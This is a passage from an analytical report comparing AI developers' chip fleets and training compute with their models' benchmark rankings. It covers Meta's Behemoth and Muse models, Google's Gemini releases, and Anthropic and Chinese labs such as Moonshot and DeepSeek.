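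Meta disclosed that it trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each, about 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak. At that speed the run would take 48 days. The full cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at the same speed per chip for the same time, would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not far below GPT-4.5's training compute. The forum thread contains the same complaint, that Meta used 32,000 chips when it should have used at least 100,000. Epoch AI also suspects that Meta never used the whole cluster for a single run. It is unclear whether Meta wanted the other chips for experiments and smaller models, was unable to make a larger run work, or had some other reason.

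Meta never released Behemoth, and there is little evidence about why. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page on his personal website, that the company aborted the model because it performed poorly. That is compatible with the benchmark results Meta advertised, since a non-reasoning model could beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics and still be far behind the reasoning models of spring 2025, while costing much more to run.

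Meta's announcement shows that post-training Behemoth was difficult. The company had to discard 95% of its example answers, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuild its reinforcement learning system to handle the model's size. Meta presented these changes as successes and reported a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency. They also illustrate the problem Epoch AI identified at OpenAI, where reinforcement learning on a very large model was slow and expensive.

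### From Llama to Muse

In 2025 Meta reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired aggressively from its rivals. According to Epoch AI, it spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Wang now leads the lab's core language-model team.

The first result came a year after Llama 4, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 8, 2026) presented a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare Meta's main releases with the best model available on the same day. The last column gives the time since another developer first released a model at least as good.

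| Meta's model | Release | ECI | Leading model | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 11.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 6.0 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 8.2 | 7 |
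| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 7.3 | 6 |

Muse Spark scored almost 20 points higher than Maverick and halved Meta's point gap to the leader. Measured in months, though, the Muse Spark models were not much closer to the leader at release than Llama 4 had been. At the end of 2025, Meta was nearly 16 months behind OpenAI, mainly because it had released nothing better than Maverick since April. Maverick was already about seven months behind at release, and the lack of a better model added the other nine.

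Meta claimed in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* that the model "advances the performance-efficiency frontier". The phrase could refer to efficiency in training, inference or both, so on its own it is weak evidence that Meta had learned to get more from its training compute.

The size of a later model is more informative. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It has two and a half times as many active parameters as Maverick and about a seventh as many as Behemoth. To match Behemoth's pretraining compute, it would need more than 200 trillion tokens, five times Scout's 40 trillion. With 40 trillion, it would use about 10^25 FLOP. Muse Spark Open was therefore very probably pretrained with less compute than Behemoth or Llama 3.1-405B, which was released in 2024.

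If the other Muse Spark models are about the same size, Meta recovered without a record pretraining run. Reinforcement learning could have added a lot of compute that this calculation doesn't include. The result still resembles OpenAI's experience with GPT-5, which also followed a disappointing large model and relied on more post-training.

Meta intends to scale up. It called Muse Spark a first step and, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on October 12, described the new Muse Wonder models as the next step on its "scaling ladder". In *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, Fried (2026) called them an important test of the company's AI investments. Meta called them its most capable models and claimed state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks they carry out as agents. Without parameter and token counts for Muse Wonder, nobody outside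 Meta can tell how much of any improvement came from a larger training run.

### Why Meta ranked low

Competition for chips inside Meta does not explain the reception of the released models. The fleet estimate already excludes chips used for Meta's recommendation systems. Even if the AI lab had only 124,000 H100e at the end of 2024, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, that fleet could have trained Scout and Maverick in less than three days. A shortage might have limited earlier experiments, but xAI did better with a fleet of about 200,000.

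Architecture is a more plausible cause. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts series, and it also introduced a new way of combining text and images, a new attention design for long texts and a new method of choosing training settings. So many changes at once make it hard to tell which one went wrong. The Fiction.live results suggest that the attention design worked less well than Meta promised. Mixture of experts itself is unlikely to be the cause, since DeepSeek-V3 uses it too, and it helped Maverick match a model with sixteen times its training compute.

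Outsiders can hardly test whether the data was at fault. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta no credit for disclosing which subjects and languages the data covered, how it was filtered, or how much of it other models had generated. Meta did disclose that the data included public posts from Facebook and Instagram. More than doubling the amount of data could have lowered its average quality, but Maverick's scores before post-training don't look like those of a model ruined by bad data.

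The lack of a reasoning model explains more of the gap. Maverick was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 4.6 behind GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model. DeepSeek's first V3, released in December 2024, had almost the same score as Maverick, and less than four weeks later DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 6.6 points higher. A similar gain would have put Meta level with Grok 3. Meta did use reinforcement learning on Maverick, but mainly to make it a general chat model, even though o1-preview had shown the benefits of reasoning training seven months before Maverick's release.

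That was a decision about methods, which makes the staff explanation attractive. Zuckerberg evidently believed it, given what he paid for new researchers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* dates the overhaul of its AI work to around August 2025, and the first Muse model appeared about eight months later. But the lab's fleet grew fourfold in 2025, and by then other developers had published a good deal about how to train reasoning models, so the old team might also have produced a much better model in 2026. The clearest change since the overhaul is that Meta releases models more often. After a year without any improvement on Maverick, it released Muse Spark and two updates between April and August, a third update on September 2 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026), and Muse Wonder six weeks later.

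## Google: Gemini's rise and the largest stock of AI chips

Google is the main test of the ownership claim because it owns more AI chips than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its stock at about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That is nearly three times OpenAI's entire fleet and four times Anthropic's. Google led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only twice between March 2023 and August 2026, for less than six weeks in total. If owning the most chips produced the best models, it should have led for most of the past three years.

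### Where the chips go

About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, the chips it designs itself, and most of the rest comes from Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cautions that H100e figures ignore differences in memory and software, so they are only approximate when comparing chips as different as these. They are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck.

Many of the chips were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that Google's stock grew from 1.4 million to 5 million H100e during 2025, or about 38% a quarter. At that pace, a three-month delay between delivery and operation would leave more than a quarter of the chips idle.

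About half of the working chips serve Google Cloud. The rest have many uses besides Gemini, including search, advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear whether the big chip owners devote the most compute to cloud customers, AI labs or their own products. DeepMind's estimated 1.6 million H100e is less than a third of what Google owns.

### The forecast of August 2023

When Patel and Nishball wrote *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Google's best model was PaLM 2, about 11 points behind GPT-4 on the ECI. They predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year, but readers took this as a forecast of who would win. Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) summarized the argument as Google winning AI because it had the most top chips, which is a claim about chip ownership. The forecast for the end of 2024 was twentyfold,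 but a repost of the opening has 100-fold, so Patel and Nishball seem to have lowered the figure after publication.

Public estimates suggest that Gemini fell short of the compute forecast. Five times GPT-4's compute is about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, used 5 × 10^25, twice GPT-4's total. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Patel and Nishball may have meant the compute Google could use across all its runs, in which case outsiders can't check the forecast.

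Gemini Ultra did about as well as GPT-4. Google announced it in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release, and opened it to the public two months later. Google advertised a score of 90.0% on the MMLU exam, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Ultra's score drew on 32 attempts per question, while GPT-4's came from one attempt after five sample questions. In Google's technical report, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models were given five sample questions, and Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both had 32 attempts.

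The ECI doesn't include Ultra, but the smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9, nine points below GPT-4 and about level with GPT-3.5. Four months after their forecast, Patel and Nishball (2023) listed Gemini Pro in *Inference Race To The Bottom* among models from five companies that could beat GPT-3.5 on various benchmarks. They said two of those companies, Mistral and xAI, had done so with teams of fewer than 20 people.

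The forecast failed partly because Patel and Nishball underestimated how fast a company could rent chips. To compare Google with OpenAI, they assumed that OpenAI's stock of GPUs would quadruple in two years, which they considered generous. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold in electrical power and about 17-fold in H100 equivalents.

### Catching up and taking the lead

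The table compares Google's main releases with the best rival model available on the same day. The scores come from Epoch AI, except those in the last row, which come from a later version of the index.

| Google's model | Release | ECI | Best rival | Google's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | GPT-4 (126.2) | −9.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | GPT-4o (128.8) | −1.6 |
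| Gemini 1.5 Pro, updated | September 2024 | 132.7 | o1-mini (136.6) | −3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | o1 (142.7) | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 154.1 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | −8.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | −5.4 |
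| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 166 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (169) | −3 |

Google closed most of the gap in the first half of 2024. The updated Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best non-reasoning model when it came out that September, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning models 12 days earlier. Google took first place six months later with its own reasoning model.

That model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored highest on the ECI and ranked first on Arena. Its two-point lead over o1 was within the margin of error, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it after 16 days. Google updated the model in June but released nothing better until November. By then, Google was more than four points behind.

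Gemini 3 Pro then put Google back in first place on both leaderboards. In the SemiAnalysis article *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) called it arguably the best model in the world at the time and said it forced OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". OpenAI regained the lead by two points with GPT-5.2 Pro, released 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Three weeks is too short for a large pretraining run, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have begun before Google's release.

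### What Google credited

Google's researchers attributed both advances to better methods at every stage of training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, credited a much stronger base model and improved post-training. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, gave the same two reasons for Gemini 3, adding that the improvement in pretraining since 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen and that he saw no sign of a limit.

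If Vinyals was right, Google and OpenAI reached nearly the same score by different methods. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's loss record, GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's, so OpenAI must have relied mainly on post-training and reasoning. Google's account fits the expectation that a company with many chips would do well at pretraining, but neither Vinyals nor thezvi said how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better data or algorithms.

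Google's technical reports don't settle this, because they give no FLOP totals. The one on Gemini 2.5 says that Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, spread across data centers. Each of those chips has a 16-bit peak of 4.59 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40% utilization, one group running for 90 days would therefore perform

8,960 × 4.59 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

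or about half of GPT-4's training compute. Two groups would match GPT-4, and ten would come to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, still less than half of the lowest estimate for Grok 3. Without the number of groups and the length of the run, it is impossible to narrow this down much. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have taken first place with a smaller run than Grok 3, which ranked below it, but nobody outside Google can confirm that.

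Google's lineup gives some evidence that a larger model isn't always better. In February 2025, Google released 2.0 Pro and an updated version of its smaller, cheaper model, 2.0 Flash, on the same day. Pro scored 135.6 and Flash scored 135.8. Gemini 3.7 Flash later beat 3.1 Pro by 2.5 points, although it benefited from six more months of progress.

### The slip in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to the best model in February 2026. For nearly six months after that, no new Gemini model scored higher, while the best score from any developer rose from 156.2 to 162.5. On August 12, Google's best model scored about as high as OpenAI's best model had eight months earlier.

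The main reason is that Google never released its expected next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in May that a major release would come in June (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Kan and colleagues reported industry rumors that Gemini 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 150.0 on the ECI, below Gemini 3 Pro. If they were right, Google had spent months on a flagship that was no improvement, much as Meta had with Behemoth.

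Outsiders attributed the delay more to staff problems than to chips. Axios reported in July that poor morale at DeepMind had contributed to it. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described a string of departures, including those of Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On August 5, Hassabis handed day-to-day management to Kavukcuoglu. News also broke that day that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start a company with three colleagues, including Vinyals. Pichai told staff that Google still had the talent, compute and distribution to compete.

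The departures can explain only part of the delay. Dean's group left after Google had missed the June date, and a late or disappointing model can also lead researchers to leave. The loss of reinforcement learning specialists, which Kan and colleagues emphasized, is a more plausible cause because the best models of 2026 depended heavily on reinforcement learning.

Kan and colleagues also blamed poor allocation of compute and a slow, timid culture. They pointed out that Google was selling large numbers of TPUs to Anthropic, a direct competitor, on long contracts. But most of the sales they counted start in the third quarter of 2026, too late to have delayed a model due in June. Google also expected the cloud business's share of its compute to rise only slightly in 2026. Google's total stock of chips was growing fast, so DeepMind probably had more of them in the spring of 2026 than when it trained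 Gemini 3 Pro.

Their argument about incentives is stronger. They estimated that Gemini was bringing in $12 billion a year, and that by the end of 2027 Google would be earning more than $190 billion a year from running other companies' AI and selling TPUs. Google can therefore make more money from its chips by supplying rivals than by trying to beat them, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack.

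### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index less than twelve weeks after Kan and colleagues wrote, on August 7, that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again "have dropped to zero". Carbon led on four of the index's nine tests, mainly in reasoning, knowledge and science, but Artificial Analysis found that it trailed in programming and professional work.

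SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry, so it has reason to make striking forecasts. Its two best-known forecasts about Gemini were both wrong. In 2023 it was too optimistic because it put too much weight on Google's chips. In 2026 it was too pessimistic, dismissing Google's chances because of staff departures and management even though Google still had more chips than anyone else.

Google had begun the recovery before it changed DeepMind's leadership. Hassabis praised the unreleased Gemini 4 in his note to staff on August 5, and Google gave the first version, Argon, to selected partners eight weeks later. Since a large training run takes three to five months, pretraining had probably started under the previous leadership.

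According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 on that month's version of the index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. It improved most on agentic tasks, which involve using tools over many steps. On Terminal Bench 4, which tests command-line work, Argon scored 57% and 3.1 Pro about 4%. Argon also made up far fewer answers than its rivals when it didn't know something. It answered 50% of factual questions correctly, five points lower than 3.1 Pro, but it didn't necessarily know less, because a model that declines to guess gets fewer questions right by luck. Still, the lower score suggests that much of Argon's improvement came from post-training rather than from the extra knowledge a larger pretraining run would normally bring.

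Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some Google employees found Argon lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. Still, Mantell and Stewart described Argon's ECI score as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 on the newer version of the Intelligence Index, third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was about level with Fable 5.2 in programming and ranked first on LiveBench (Faisal, *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Four releases this close together are unlikely to have come from separate large pretraining runs, so the later models probably reflect further post-training.

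Google's compute may be doing more to lower its prices than to raise its models' rank. On programming tasks, Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2. Argon used more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra, yet it cost 40% less than Astra during a half-price launch offer and about 20% more at the standard price. A company with cheap chips of its own can afford to let its models use more tokens or charge less for them, but leaderboards that rank models only by score don't reflect either advantage.

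### A late payoff or no lasting lead?

Epoch AI's scores and release dates show who had the top-scoring model on each day from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 13, 2026.

| Developer | Days in first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,020 | 82% |
| Anthropic | 189 | 15% |
| Google | 39 | 3% |
| Meta and xAI | 0 | 0% |

These counts treat even a tiny lead as first place and omit models without an ECI score. Including Gemini 1.0 Ultra might add a few weeks to Google's total. On the Intelligence Index, Carbon added less than three weeks in autumn 2026. No plausible correction would give Google a lead as long as the ownership claim implies.

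New chips may take time to improve a developer's models. Google's stock of AI chips nearly quadrupled in 2025, and if the lag is six months to a year, the benefits should have begun to appear in models released from mid-2026 onward. Gemini 4 fits that timing. Google's best ECI score rose by nine points between early September and October, after barely changing since February.

But OpenAI and Anthropic were improving too, so Google's position relative to them improved much less. It was 1.6 points behind in February, 8.3 behind in July and 3 behind in October. The new chips may have helped Google recover from a failed flagship faster than Meta, which took a year to replace Llama 4. So far, though, they have not put Google in a better relative position than it held at the start of the year.

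OpenAI had the top-scoring model for more than 14 times as many days as Google over 2024 and 2025. The share of Google's chips that reaches DeepMind doesn't explain this difference either, because DeepMind's and OpenAI's chip fleets were about the same size at the end of both years, within the uncertainty of the estimates.

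## Anthropic and the Chinese developers: high rank with less compute

Anthropic and three Chinese developers are the clearest cases of developers ranking higher in models than in compute. Anthropic ended 2025 with about 68% of OpenAI's estimated compute fleet, and its cloud bill for the year was about 42% of OpenAI's, but in June 2026 it took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By August, the three Chinese developers, which probably have much less compute than Anthropic, were level with Google, Meta and xAI.

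### How large an exception Anthropic is

In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with 90% intervals that overlap almost completely. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 60% chance that Fable 5 was the better model. OpenAI moved ahead again in September with GPT-6 Astra, and the two companies were tied in October and November. It is safer to say that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI than that it took the lead.

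Anthropic matched OpenAI with two thirds of the compute, which is a smaller achievement than it sounds because its fleet was only about three months behind OpenAI's. At the recent pace of progress, three months is worth 3.5 ECI points, so Fable 5 should have scored 3.5 points below OpenAI's best model. It scored 0.8 points above it. That is a little over 4 points better than expected, and errors in the scores and the fleet estimates could account for much of the difference.

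Anthropic's compute gap with OpenAI shrinks further if only research and development count. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If Anthropic was already using two thirds of its fleet for research and development at the end of 2025, it had around 90% as much compute for that purpose as OpenAI, which used about half of its own. On that assumption, a tie between their models is hardly surprising.

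### OpenAI's memo to investors

OpenAI saw the difference in compute as much more important. In April 2026 it sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". taekim, who reviewed the memo, quotes OpenAI as calling scale "a real differentiator" and its own growth "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and was planning for 30 GW by 2030. It expected Anthropic to reach only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, and argued that a company short of compute would eventually be less able to improve its products and serve customers.

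OpenAI was right about Anthropic's compute shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying Claude customers were running into usage limits and outages that spring. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits. Anthropic was also scheduling training around peak hours, though Axios' source gave cost as the reason.

Anthropic grew despite the shortage. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion for Anthropic and about $6.7 billion for OpenAI. These figures overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens that customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share. But that difference doesn't as easily explain why Anthropic's sales more than doubled in one quarter while OpenAI's rose 18%. Fable 5 came out in the same quarter, about two months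 after the memo.

The third quarter went better for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered weak by the company's standards. His explanations include GPT-6 Astra, customers' dislike of several Opus models and Fable's problems with data retention. He does not list a lack of compute, although he thinks Anthropic will need more than the roughly $800 billion of compute it has committed to buy.

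So far, OpenAI has been right that Anthropic was short of compute but wrong about how much this would matter. Its forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 looks low compared with outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW, but the actual figure won't be known until the year is over. The longer-term forecasts may still come true.

### The gap in spending

The claim that OpenAI's lead was widening has held up worst. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those average rates, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's, going from 42% of OpenAI's to parity in about three years.

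Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, so the gap in spending began to close only in 2026, a sudden change that the averages don't show. In the table, Anthropic's first-quarter figure is the $8.9 billion for the half-year minus the $5.6 billion for the second quarter. OpenAI's quarterly figures are estimates that assume its $50 billion budget for 2026 is spent at a steadily growing rate that triples over a year.

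| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $7.9 billion | 42% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $10.4 billion | 54% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | $13.7 billion | About 70% |

Part of the increase probably reflects higher prices, especially for the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Even so, Anthropic was catching up quickly while Claude rose to the top.

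Claude's rise came too early to be explained by Anthropic catching up in compute. A model released in June 2026 depends mostly on chips that its developer had six months to a year earlier. Over that period, Anthropic's fleet was between about 60 and 68% the size of OpenAI's, and its spending had not begun to catch up with OpenAI's. The chips Anthropic added in the summer of 2026 came too late for Fable 5 and probably for most of the work on Fable 5.2. They should matter more for the models of 2027.

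### When good models buy chips

The order of events suggests that Anthropic's model rank also influenced its compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, around the time when You and Bye think coding agents may have become useful enough for demand to take off. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of the year to more than $30 billion in early April and reportedly $65 billion by the end of July. The large increase in compute spending, including the rental of Colossus 1 from May, came only after revenue had started to rise.

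When Opus 4.5 came out, it scored 150.0 on the ECI, three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Customers were evidently paying for something that this general index measures poorly, most likely the model's usefulness as a programming agent.

A developer can even get chips before it has the revenue to pay for them. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind this plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and another $15.2 billion to build data centers.

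Anthropic's suppliers took on much of the risk. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt carries 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion scheduled by summer 2027. They were lending against Anthropic's future payments, so they probably would not have made the loans without demand for its models.

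OpenAI went through the same sequence earlier. You and Bye put its 2022 revenue at a reported $28 million. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised that to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and OpenAI's fleet then grew about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI therefore ranked first in compute at the end of 2025 partly because it had the best model in 2023.

This is called reverse causation, and it can make the fleet claim look better supported than it is. If Anthropic passed OpenAI in compute during 2027 and also had the best model, the two rankings would agree on first place that year, even though Anthropic had led the model ranking before it led in compute. Using each lab's fleet from before a model's release removes only part of the problem, because an earlier good model may have brought in the money for that fleet.

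Google, Meta and xAI are a cleaner test because search, advertising and Elon Musk's fundraising paid for most of their chips. Of the three, Google had the largest chip fleet at the end of 2025 and the best model in August 2026, but the three developers' models were too close in performance for this to be conclusive.

### The Chinese models

Chinese developers are an even better test of how well a lab can do with little compute. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It scored 157.3, level with Google's best model of August. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, were close behind. The table shows the best model from each developer except Anthropic and OpenAI as of August 13. The last column gives the time since another developer first released a model at least as good.

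| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 6 |
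| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 143.4–150.5 | 10 |

The first six were within about two points of each other, so their exact order means little, but Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were clearly in the same group as three of the five developers with the most compute. If all three Chinese companies rank below those five in compute, adding them to the August comparison lowers the rank correlation from 0.6 to between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on their order.

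Moonshot has risen further since then. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but behind Claude Opus 5.5 and, reportedly, Meta's Muse Wonder Full.

### What is known of their compute

Epoch AI's fleet estimates don't cover any Chinese developer. The Chinese training runs are easier to estimate, because several of the developers have published the parameter and token counts that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret. The 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens) then gives the approximate pretraining compute.

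| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 |

Grok 3, released five months before Kimi K2, scored 139.1 after a training run of 3 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Moonshot matched xAI's model with about a hundredth of the compute. If better methods are worth a fourfold increase in compute each year, five months of progress explains less than a factor of two of this hundredfold difference. The comparison is some of the strongest evidence against the training-run claim, although the compute estimates for the Chinese models leave out post-training.

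Few comparable figures exist for the newer models. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. That suggests a much larger training run than Kimi K2's, but the training compute can't be calculated without the number of active parameters and training tokens.

Spending figures suggest that at least some Chinese developers' total compute is also very small. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute, about a nineteenth of what Anthropic spent in 2025, though the periods differ. At fourfold growth a year, Z.ai's spending is about two years behind Anthropic's, but its best model at the end of 2025, GLM-4.7, was less than nine months behind the frontier.

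The Chinese companies also have much less revenue to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses, but a start-up like Moonshot has to rely on investors, so it still has far less compute than Anthropic despite its good models.

### Export controls

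Export controls limit Chinese developers' compute, as money does. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800, which has slower connections between chips, to comply with those rules. The government banned exports of the H800 as well in October 2023, and has tightened and loosened the limits several times since.

DeepSeek-V3 shows why such rules have not kept Chinese developers from training good models. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using 2.8 million chip-hours. The first phase of xAI's Colossus had almost 50 times as many chips. A country with a severe chip shortage can still have enough for several training runs of DeepSeek-V3's size.

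The shortage has more effect on experiments and on serving users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Export controls may have made it harder for Moonshot to add chips, but Anthropic, which faced no such restriction, also ran short that year. Krywko points out that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware. More people can therefore use Kimi than Moonshot could serve with its own small fleet.

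Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, a "remote access loophole" that Lambert (2026) was still discussing in December in *Podcast #21*. Rented chips make a Chinese developer's fleet hard to estimate from imports, so it may be larger than outsiders think.

### Published methods and rivals' outputs

A developer that follows others can avoid some of their failed experiments. Four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, DeepSeek released R1 and published a working method for training such models. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. Experiments and other research take up most of a lab's research and development compute, so knowing in advance what works could save a lot of it.

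The spending data only weakly support this explanation. If the Chinese developers were skipping most of the experiments, final training runs should take up a much larger share of their research and development compute than of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu estimate that the share is only slightly larger at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI, excluding MiniMax's video models.

Developers can also train their models on the answers of a rival's model. OpenAI suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies, and nobody outside the companies involved has been able to measure how much the practice helped.

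If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but post-training needs much less data. DeepSeek taught several small models to reason with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. So Claude's answers could have saved these companies a lot of work on post-training. But the answers don't determine rank, since Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, which had the weakest model in the August table.

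### How many months they trail

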